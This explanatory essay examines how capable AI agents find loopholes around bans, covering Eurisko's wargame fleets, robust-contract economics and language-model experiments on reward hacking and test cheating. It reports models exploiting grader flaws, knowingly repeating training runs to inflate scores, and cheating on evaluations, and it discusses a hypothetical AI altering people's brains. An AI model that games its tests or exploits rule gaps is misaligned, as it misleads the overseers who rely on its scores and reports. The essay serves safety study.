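A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because any fine above 0.2, even a fine of a million, makes the agent switch to its second plan. To get the plan they want, the people must also make the second plan worth less than 6 to the agent, but they can't write a penalty for a plan they haven't thought of.

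The same ban would work on a less capable agent that had thought of only the first and third plans. People who tested the ban on this agent would conclude that the ban was good. If they then improved the agent until it thought of the second plan, the unchanged ban would fail.

Yudkowsky calls the agent's second choice the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, his entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it gets better at planning, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts to design a new one. After later patches, it considers paying people to hand out the drugs, and then running an advertising campaign. After one more patch, it goes back to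 taking out the rubbish and all seems well. But when it has become too capable for the programmers to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

Arbital notes that people do something similar when they follow the letter of a law and ignore its spirit. For example, if a government taxed houses with more than six windows, builders might put in six very large ones.

Even a clever machine might not work out what its programmers meant after the first few patches, according to the entry, because a simple word can stand for something very complicated. No simple rule separates poisonous molecules from harmless ones, for example. Similarly, "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" is a short instruction only for a listener who already knows what people count as bad.

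### Rich domains

The argument only works in a domain with many possible plans. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search, and we can't put firm limits on what an agent could achieve there.

Noughts and crosses isn't rich. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so we can check them all. If we forbid a player to use the centre square, we can be certain that no other square does the same job. But somebody who forbids heroin can't be certain that no other chemical has much the same effect.

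Suppose that 20 plans would suit an agent better than the one people want, and that the people writing the rules have a 90% chance of noticing each. The agent needs to find only one that they missed. If the chances are independent, the rule writers have only a 12% chance of noticing all 20. With 200 such plans, even a 99% chance of noticing each leaves only a 13% chance of noticing them all.

In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. Someone who thinks of cocaine will probably think of other drugs too, and can cover them all with one rule. But whatever kept the rule-writers from noticing one plan may also have kept them from noticing others like it.

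Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict which it will use. The usual reason is that it is better than us at the task. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But an agent less capable than us overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. The evolved programs that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's tests are an example.

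There is also a strong form, in which we wouldn't recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over surfaces in the rooms. But if we showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't see why it would cool anything, because they don't know the physics it relies on.

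This matters for people who hope to check an AI's plans before it acts. They would object to a plan that mentions heroin, but they might see no harm in a plan that relies on facts they don't know. Refusing every plan they don't fully understand would be safer, but it would also rule out useful plans, just as an eleventh-century householder with that policy would have rejected the design for an air conditioner.

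### What happened with Eurisko

People who discuss this argument sometimes cite Eurisko, a program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a science-fiction wargame. In the usual story, the program won a national tournament with a bizarre fleet, the organisers changed the rules to stop it, and it won again.

Lenat's own report, *EURISKO*, supports the outline. It describes how players had a budget of a trillion credits and over a hundred pages of rules about how to spend it. Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, which "nullified most of the unusual features" of the fleet. But the new rules opened up different combinations to exploit, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

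*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes Eurisko's first fleet, which had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most players entered about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle, Eurisko lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 out of 20. Some retellings wrongly call Eurisko's ships lightly armoured.

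Lenat won by working with a program, and together they had far more practice than it seems. His team had never played, but the program had simulated about 10,000 battles. Lenat left it running overnight, then encouraged its promising ideas in the morning and weeded out its mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

Lenat probably had some idea of the 1982 rule changes five months before the tournament. A file from his Stanford directory, dated February 1982, contains a draft of possible changes, Housman (1982), *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, though the draft makes clear that nobody had officially adopted them yet. Lenat also told Johnson that the organisers didn't announce the final rules until a week or so before the tournament, which makes the second win sound like a faster adaptation than it probably was.

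Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, was clearly trying to close loopholes. One of his proposals would give every shot a small chance of getting through the thickest armour. Another deals with ships that are impossible to hit, one of which Eurisko had designed. But human players had found loopholes too. Many had tried to use robot pilots to get around a limit on the number of pilots, so Housman suggested making the ban on robots more specific. Others bought single batteries of many different weapons only to benefit from a rule about how damage reduces batteries.

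In a companion article, Lenat describes one loophole in more detail. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from the fighting as fuel tankers. Eurisko's fleet used warships as its tankers and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers then made swapping slower. According to Lenat, their changes created more loopholes than they removed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

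This is good evidence that people who patch a complicated set of rules may open new gaps. It is weaker evidence about the *nearest* unblocked strategy, since Lenat says the second fleet exploited a different set of combinations. The evidence also covers only two tournaments and comes mainly from Lenat, the winner. A hobby blog, exiledfog's *Note to Self* (2025), warns that the story is turning into legend.

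The case also doesn't show that a program has to be more intelligent than the people who write the rules. Eurisko could do far less than the humans it beat, but it could test thousands of fleets, and the other players presumably couldn't.

The organisers eventually stopped Eurisko by telling Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again. He retired the program. That kept out every fleet it could design, so the organisers no longer had to foresee the next one. The threat worked because Lenat cared whether the tournament survived.

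### Rules that don't list what they forbid

A jailer who tells his prisoner not to use the door has forbidden one way out. If he puts her in a room with no opening wider than a fist, he has ruled out doors, windows, chimneys and any other opening she might climb through, including kinds he has never heard of. He doesn't have to predict her plan, but he does have to be right that every plan requires her to pass through the walls and that the walls will hold.

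People can often write rules this way. A company that gives an employee a payment card with a £500 limit doesn't need a list of forbidden purchases. The employee can still waste £500, but he can't spend £5,000 on that card, however cleverly he chooses what to buy. Such a rule can fail if he finds a way to spend the company's money without the card, or if the bank adds up the spending wrongly.

How well a rule works can depend heavily on the measurements used to enforce it. In Ofria's experiment, the first rule already covered a whole class of mutants, but programs got around it because he measured their speed in a separate test environment.

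Arbital recommends letting an AI use only approved strategies, rather than any strategy that isn't banned. This forbids by default anything that nobody has thought of, including good ideas. The approval has to cover whole strategies and not just single actions, because even ten approved actions can be combined in far more ways than anyone could check.

We can contain even a noughts-and-crosses player only if it can't affect anything outside the game. Yudkowsky points out that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is much richer than any board. A program that could also influence its opponent or the people nearby would have more than nine squares to choose from. So we need to know whether a particular agent, given its connections to the world, has few enough options for us to check.

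### An agent with no use for the loophole

In the three-plan example, the ban fails because the agent values the second plan at 9.8. If it valued that plan at 3, it would do what people wanted, even if it knew about the loophole and the people didn't.

In a comment on Arbital's entry, the researcher Paul Christiano agrees that nobody could safely build a machine that maximises some simple goal and then add penalties for bad behaviour. But he thinks this design is so obviously doomed that reasonable people won't try it, and will instead build systems that don't maximise an explicit goal. He therefore sees the problem as an argument against one kind of design, and expects that a design that avoids it will also avoid many other problems.

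Christiano proposed agents that do whatever they expect their overseers to approve of. Yudkowsky suspects that the problem would come back with such agents. He thinks that if somebody worked out the details, the agent would probably at some point search a rich space of options for whatever scored highest, and that the highest-scoring option might be something its overseers hadn't meant to approve.

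This disagreement is partly about what people will build, so analysing bans cannot settle it. The disagreement does show that the most important condition is how an agent ranks the unwanted plans. An agent that ranks them highest puts all its planning ability into finding the gap in the rule, while one that ranks them low may never look for it.

Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a machine might learn from bans what people really want. His example is a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that as well, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong would have the robot treat each ban as an example and try to infer the general rule behind them, presumably not to break vases.

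Armstrong hopes this could go much further. A robot banned from breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might work out that it also shouldn't imprison small children. He asks whether this is possible, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead.

Readers of the post disagreed about which rule a machine would learn. One argued that learning systems tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward a machine by pressing a button whenever it does well, "get the button pressed" is a simpler account of its rewards than "do what people value", and fits them at least as well. Armstrong agreed with one criticism and said he no longer really agreed with his post.

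A third reader found the example odd. If a grandfather scolds a child for breaking a white vase, the child doesn't conclude that it's fine to break blue ones. A machine that understood people as well as the child does wouldn't either. This is a fair objection to the robot example, and it is stronger now that AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing. But a tax lawyer may understand what a law was meant to achieve and still look for a way around it. Learning the general rule will help only if the machine also comes to care about it.

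### What unpredictability implies

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligent system will do, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could predict all its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligent system as more intelligent than any person.

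The proof is about predicting every decision, so some decisions may still be predictable. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can often predict a perfect player's next move without being a superintelligence. Yampolskiy also says that statistical predictions can do better than chance. A person who predicts a system's decisions correctly 95% of the time hasn't matched the system, but may know enough to decide whether to switch it on.

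The proof also doesn't rule out predicting results. The designers of Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they could expect it to play to win. If you ask an excellent driver to take you to the airport, you may not be able to predict the route, but you can be fairly sure you will get there. This is reassuring only if the driver wants to go where you do. When a very capable agent has a goal that people dislike, the predictable result may be that it achieves that goal.

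Yampolskiy quotes two writers who think we could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligent machines. Nick Bostrom expects such machines would spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also thinks we could infer a lot about how the machines would use what they reached from the values of the people who build them. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests identifying what the laws of physics would still rule out.

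Physical limits apply to every planner, however intelligent. We can be confident that none will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, because we understand chemical reactions well enough to know that they don't change one element into another. But the rules people usually care about forbid things that are physically possible, such as an AI persuading someone to do something foolish. We also know much less about human psychology than about chemistry, so we are less able to say what would be impossible there.

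Yampolskiy concludes from AI's unpredictability that it can never be 100% safe, though we can make it safer. The proof of unpredictability alone doesn't support this. Nobody can predict what a strong chess program will play, but we can know that every move will be legal if the surrounding software rejects illegal ones. Whether that is enough for safety depends on what else the program can affect.

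The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide for *every* program whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem doesn't rule out proving what a given program will do, and engineers can design programs to make such proofs easy.

### Paying someone whose actions you can't list

Economists have studied a similar problem for employers. An employer sees what a worker produces but not how he produces it. She knows some of the things he could do, but he may know others. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what she should offer to pay him if she can't say how likely the unknown actions are. Carroll assumes she judges each contract by the worst result it could give her.

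Suppose she pays the worker a share *a* of what he produces. Let *y* be the expected output of the action he takes, *c* its cost to him in effort or money, and *V*₀ the most he could earn, after costs, from the actions she knows about.

1. The worker could always take the best known action, so he will choose another only if it leaves him at least as well off: a·y − c ≥ V₀.
2. His costs are never below zero, so his pay must be at least V₀ as well: a·y ≥ V₀.
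3. The employer keeps (1 − a)·y, which is (1 − a)/a times his pay.

So she is certain of receiving at least:

(1 − a)/a × V₀

For instance, if she pays him one-third of output and knows he could earn 400, she can count on at least 800. She doesn't need to know anything about his other options, because any option that tempts him must also produce something for her.

To find the best share, suppose she knows of one action, which produces 100 and costs the worker 25. He would earn 100a − 25 from it, so her guarantee is:

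(1 − a)/a × (100a − 25) = 125 − 100a − 25/a

The two subtracted amounts always multiply to 2,500, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. They are equal when a is one half, and the guarantee is then 125 − 50 − 50 = 25.

| Worker's share | Worker earns from the known action | Employer gets from the known action | Employer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
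| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.75 |

With a 50% share, the worst case is that the worker knows an effortless action that produces slightly more than 50. He prefers it because it earns him slightly more than 25, and the employer also gets slightly more than 25. If the effortless action produced only 40, it would earn him 20 and he would ignore it.

Protection against unknown actions is expensive. If the employer were certain that the worker had no other options, she could pay him just enough to cover his costs and keep nearly 75. If she gives him a 50% share instead, she keeps only 50, even if he had no other options.

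A target is less reliable than a share. Suppose the employer pays him 50 if he produces at least 60, and nothing otherwise. If he takes the known action, both of them get what they would get with equal shares. But he may also know an effortless gamble with a 51% chance of producing 60 and a 49% chance of producing nothing. It earns him 25.5 on average, so he takes it, and her average falls to 5.1. With equal shares, the gamble would have earned him only 15.3.

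Carroll proves that no other single contract, however complicated, has a better guarantee than the best fixed share. The employer knows for certain only the least the worker will settle for, and she can best turn that into a minimum for herself by taking a share of output. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove, however, that picking the share at random in the right way can raise the guarantee, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large.

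This answers the problem of unlisted actions. The employer forbids nothing, and the worker can't leave her with less than 25, however many new methods he thinks of. But some of the model's assumptions about the worker may be false of an AI.

### Where the guarantee could fail for AI

Carroll's worker wants his pay, and the employer knows how much he wants it compared with avoiding effort. It isn't obvious what would correspond to pay for an AI. Developers can train a system with rewards, but they can't assume it will then pursue those rewards as the worker pursues money.

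The employer also pays for the output she wants. If the worker could raise the recorded output without producing anything, he could earn his share while she got nothing. For many things people want from AI, such as honest advice, they have only a rough measure of success.

Carroll assumes that the worker gains nothing from any action except his pay. The employer still has a guarantee if unknown actions could benefit the worker slightly in some other way. In the example, if such a benefit could be worth up to 11 to him, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to 16. If it could be worth 75, no contract guarantees the employer anything. Carroll says the model is therefore unsuitable where the worker might be able to steal all the output. People who fear that an AI would seize resources for its own purposes are worried about this case.

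The assumption that matters most for AI may be that the worst possible output is zero. Suppose instead that some unknown action could lose the employer 1,000, and that she still can't pay the worker less than nothing. Carroll's formula then has to measure output from that worst case. The best contract pays the worker about 166 for the known action, which produces only 100, and guarantees only that the employer won't lose more than about 207, so she would do better not to hire him. Paying a share of the output works well if an unexpected action would at worst waste the employer's time, but it works badly if one might do serious damage, such as burning down the factory.

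### Saying nothing about an option

In Carroll's model, the employer knows less than the worker about what the worker can do. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012) reverse this in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*. Their worker may never have thought about how hard to work and just follow a habit. The employer can point out that the worker has a choice, perhaps by writing it into the contract, or say nothing and rely on the habit.

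An employer can pay a fixed wage to a worker who hasn't thought about her effort. Once she realises she could do less, the employer has to tie her pay to results to keep her working. Results depend partly on luck, and the worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to pay her extra to accept it.

Von Thadden and Zhao prove that the employer should keep quiet if the worker's habitual effort is close enough to the ideal level. If she is far too lazy, the employer should tell her and pay for better work. The employer should also tell her if she is far too diligent, because her wage has to make up for the unnecessary effort. They suggest sick leave as an example, since firms often say little about it and hope that employees will take roughly the right amount.

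The employer may not know which workers have already realised that they have a choice. Workers who have can accept the fixed wage and make little effort. Suppose that under a fixed wage the employer makes 50 from each unaware worker and 20 from each aware one. If he explains the choice to everyone and pays by results, he makes 40 from each. He earns more by keeping quiet only if fewer than a third of the workers are aware. In the full model the employer can offer several contracts at once, but there is still a threshold of this kind. Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, also finds a trade-off in deciding whether to make a worker aware, between giving her incentives and getting her to accept the job.

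Someone writing rules for an AI has to make a similar choice, since banning an action also draws attention to it. If the jailer hangs a sign on the window telling prisoners not to climb out, the woman will learn that she could.

But silence works only until the agent finds out for itself. In von Thadden and Zhao's model, an unaware worker learns about her choice only if the employer tells her. A capable planner may be searching for options all the time, and one trained on human writing has probably read about many that its developers would prefer not to mention. An agent may even take the silence as a clue. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, point out that someone who knows she may be unaware of something relevant can turn down a contract because it looks too good to be true.

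Copies of the same AI system would also tend to think of the same things. An employer with a hundred workers may find that three have noticed a gap in their contracts, and can tolerate that, but a company running a hundred copies of one program may find that either none or nearly all of them have noticed one. The company would do better to use safeguards that work whether or not the program has noticed the gap, just as bars on the jailer's window would hold whether or not the woman had thought of climbing out.

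## What have experiments with AI systems shown about finding and using strategies?

Telling someone about a strategy can show whether they had failed to use it only because they hadn't thought of it. Researchers have tried this with language models, AI systems that learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text. In other experiments, they removed the knowledge that a strategy depends on and measured what the models then did. Researchers have also tested whether models can come up with strategies that nobody has shown them.

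### Telling models about a strategy

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the person who set the task didn't intend, as GenProg did by returning an empty list. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack. Most of the tests used models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

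Hu and colleagues had a model write two sets of documents. The "hacking" documents describe a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise its reward and often hacks. The "no-hacking" documents describe a Claude that does what users want and never hacks. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains an example of it. They trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks such as writing a favourable review of a phone, in which exaggerating counted as a hack. The table shows how often two of the models hacked their tasks.

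| Model | No extra documents | Hacking documents | No-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model. One of the other models didn't hack more after the hacking documents, and another didn't hack less after the no-hacking documents.

The no-hacking documents lowered the rate of hacking, even though they seem to have made the XL model think about reward more often. The models wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad, and the share of the XL model's answers with reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. (After the hacking documents it was 7.3%.) If the documents worked only by bringing hacking to mind, both sets should have raised the rate of hacking, so this result is evidence about choosing a strategy more than about conceiving of one.

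In another test, the models got programming puzzles along with the code that would grade their answers. The code had a flaw, and comments in the code pointed it out, so the models didn't have to find it themselves. A model that had read no extra documents tried to exploit the flaw in 0.02% of cases. The rate was 0.09% for models that had read the hacking documents and 0.01% for those that had read the no-hacking documents.

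The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested also read about a solution and mostly didn't use it. But their solution was a legitimate way to do the task, so they had no obvious reason to avoid it and probably didn't see that it would help. The models with the grading code may have understood the flaw and chosen not to exploit it.

When Hu and colleagues gave the models more realistic training in how to be a good assistant, attempts to exploit the grading code fell to zero or close to it. Some milder effects survived, such as a tendency to agree with the user's politics. Training on documents about hacking may also have a delayed effect. In another experiment, models given some of this assistant training showed very little reward-seeking. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those previously trained on the hacking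 documents reasoned about getting reward much more often.

Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their two sets of text contained about 92 million and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a few articles about a loophole might have no measurable effect.

### Removing what a model knows

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dangerous uses of biology from a body of text, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents. The resulting models did much worse on questions about the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, but about as well on other questions.

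O'Brien and colleagues compared this filtering with circuit breaking, a method that leaves the knowledge in a model but disrupts its internal processing when the subject comes up. The two methods worked about equally well on ordinary tests. When the researchers trained the models further on unrelated encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still couldn't answer the questions. The filtered models also held up well under 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

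Two models may give the same wrong answers, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because it has the knowledge but can't use it. An ordinary test won't show the difference, but further training may.

The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question. Models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage. Filtering therefore protects less if the model can search the web.

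These tests were about facts, and strategies may be harder to remove. A model usually can't work out the result of an experiment it has never read about, but a prisoner who has never heard of picking locks might work out how to do it from knowing how locks work. A jailer could hardly remove all the knowledge the prisoner might use to do this.

### Does reinforcement learning add strategies?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. This training could give a model new strategies, or it could only make the model more likely to use strategies it already tried occasionally.

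Researchers tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a small chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a large chance of solving it at least once over many attempts.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Afterwards, it has a 60% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two.

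| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 48% | 80% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants an answer now, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

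A model can get a mathematics answer right by luck, especially if it has many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On one test, the base model solved 25 problems only rarely, in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. In another comparison, a base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it might have written them itself.

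These results bear mainly on conceiving, because the models had no reason to hold back a correct answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training may add so little. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

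Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful approach more likely. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The real formula adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight about 99% of the time, so the discovery probability limits this kind of training too.

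Cai and colleagues got around this by giving the models worked solutions to some of the problems they struggled with. They had each of five models try every problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and did all of this three times. Given 256 attempts at each test problem, the trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more of the problems than the base models did. Models trained by reinforcement learning without the worked solutions solved 0.5 points fewer than the base models.

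Yue and colleagues also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions. So a few examples helped these models in the same way that a passer-by's remark would help the woman in the locked room.

Researchers disagree about the limits of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues don't claim that the limit is permanent. They note that programs trained with reinforcement learning have discovered new strategies in games such as Go, and suggest that language models might do the same with more training, better exploration and more interaction with their surroundings. The models they compared in mathematics had at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and answered each question in a single response.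 The results therefore provide little evidence about much larger systems that work on a problem for days and learn from the results of their actions.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do things it could already do, it can still undermine a constraint. Suppose a model finds a way around a rule once in 2,000 attempts. Someone who tests it 100 times has a 95% chance of never seeing this. If later training rewards the behaviour, the model may start doing it most of the time without learning to do anything new.

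### Inventing a method nobody has shown them

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested invention more directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to devise a new way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

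On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, so over the same amount of time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Failure to conceive of the better method may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the paper and still didn't match its results. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results, either because it couldn't make the method work or because it didn't recognise that the method was worth more effort.

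*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. AI agents had six days and a computing budget to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. The agents struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved their time and to recognise when an approach had failed. Automated review tools identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them and kept pursuing unpromising directions.

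In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four research projects, three of which failed. One recurring problem was a bias towards whatever was standard in the training data. Strong chess players had similar trouble seeing past the smothered mate, because a familiar method got in the way of a better one.

AI may be starting to contribute more ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Somebody had already thought of those tasks. But *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked its researchers where their main ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the first stage of training credited every central idea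 to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One said the assistant had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after the assistant suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people.

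### A counterexample in mathematics

The clearest case of an AI finding something that people had missed comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map keeps nearby points apart everywhere, it must keep all points apart. Other kinds of maps can do the first without the second. For example, when a spiral ramp is lit from directly above, two points close together on the ramp have different shadows on the ground, but a point one full turn higher up has the same shadow as the point below it.

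In July 2026, an AI-assisted search showed that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map, which turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the map sends nearby points to different points. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as readers can check by hand. The two-number case is still open.

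*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. It reports that the original announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. So the AI helped find a way to reach a goal that a person had supplied.

Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force. For the map to keep nearby points apart, as many as 1,299 coefficients in a certain calculation must all be zero, but the map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Even if each of those 360 could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

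Mathematicians later worked out that the example comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three linear factors, A, B and C, can be split as A × BC, B × AC or C × AB, so three different starting points lead to the same result. This explanation makes the map much less mysterious, but someone who saw only the formula could confirm that it worked without knowing what had led to it.

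Fable helped overturn a famous conjecture, but Fable 5 couldn't improve a training method. One likely reason is that the mathematician's test is exact and takes minutes, so a model can quickly check many candidates. Testing an idea about training takes hours of computing, and luck can make a good idea look bad or a bad one look good. The same ability to think of options may therefore lead to a discovery in one field but not in another.

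Epoch AI chose its task in advance and reported a failure, whereas the counterexample became news because it was a success. One success proves that an AI can find a solution that experts had missed, but not how often this happens. Epoch AI's study is also limited, because it used only one task.

A record result needn't involve a new strategy either. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI system that made a piece of code used in biology run over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best humans but executed it better.

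### Do more capable models use forbidden means more often?

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts both exploiting bugs in a test and using strategies the task disallows as cheating.

This comparison covers a single setup and only the cheating METR detected. It also doesn't show why the rate was so high. The model may have thought of more ways to cheat than the others did, or it may have been more willing to use them.

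A low rate would be just as hard to interpret. It also wouldn't show whether a model that passes up one forbidden method will use the nearest unblocked strategy instead.

A rate like this combines several things:

P(success) = P(thinks of it) × P(tries it, having thought of it) × P(succeeds, having tried it)

Suppose two models can both easily carry out a forbidden strategy. One rarely finds the strategy but always uses it when it does, while the other always finds it but rarely uses it.

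| | Thinks of it | Uses it if it thinks of it | Uses it overall | Uses it after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware model | 3% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Restrained model | 100% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A tester can't tell these models apart without giving them a hint, even though one would become unsafe if somebody mentioned the strategy and the other wouldn't.

Hints are an imperfect test because they can also change what a model is willing to do. Hu and colleagues' hacking documents stated that Claude often hacks, which may have made hacking seem normal to the models. A hint in the instructions might look like permission, or make a model suspect that someone is testing it.

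Testers can also learn whether a model thought of a strategy by reading what it writes while it works. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Owen and Bye report that both had recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores but did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

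Drawing a conclusion is harder when a model never mentions an option. The model may not have thought of the option, or may have rejected it without writing that down. And if training, which selects behavior without foresight, has given the model a habit that gets around a rule, the model may use the habit without describing it as a way around the rule.
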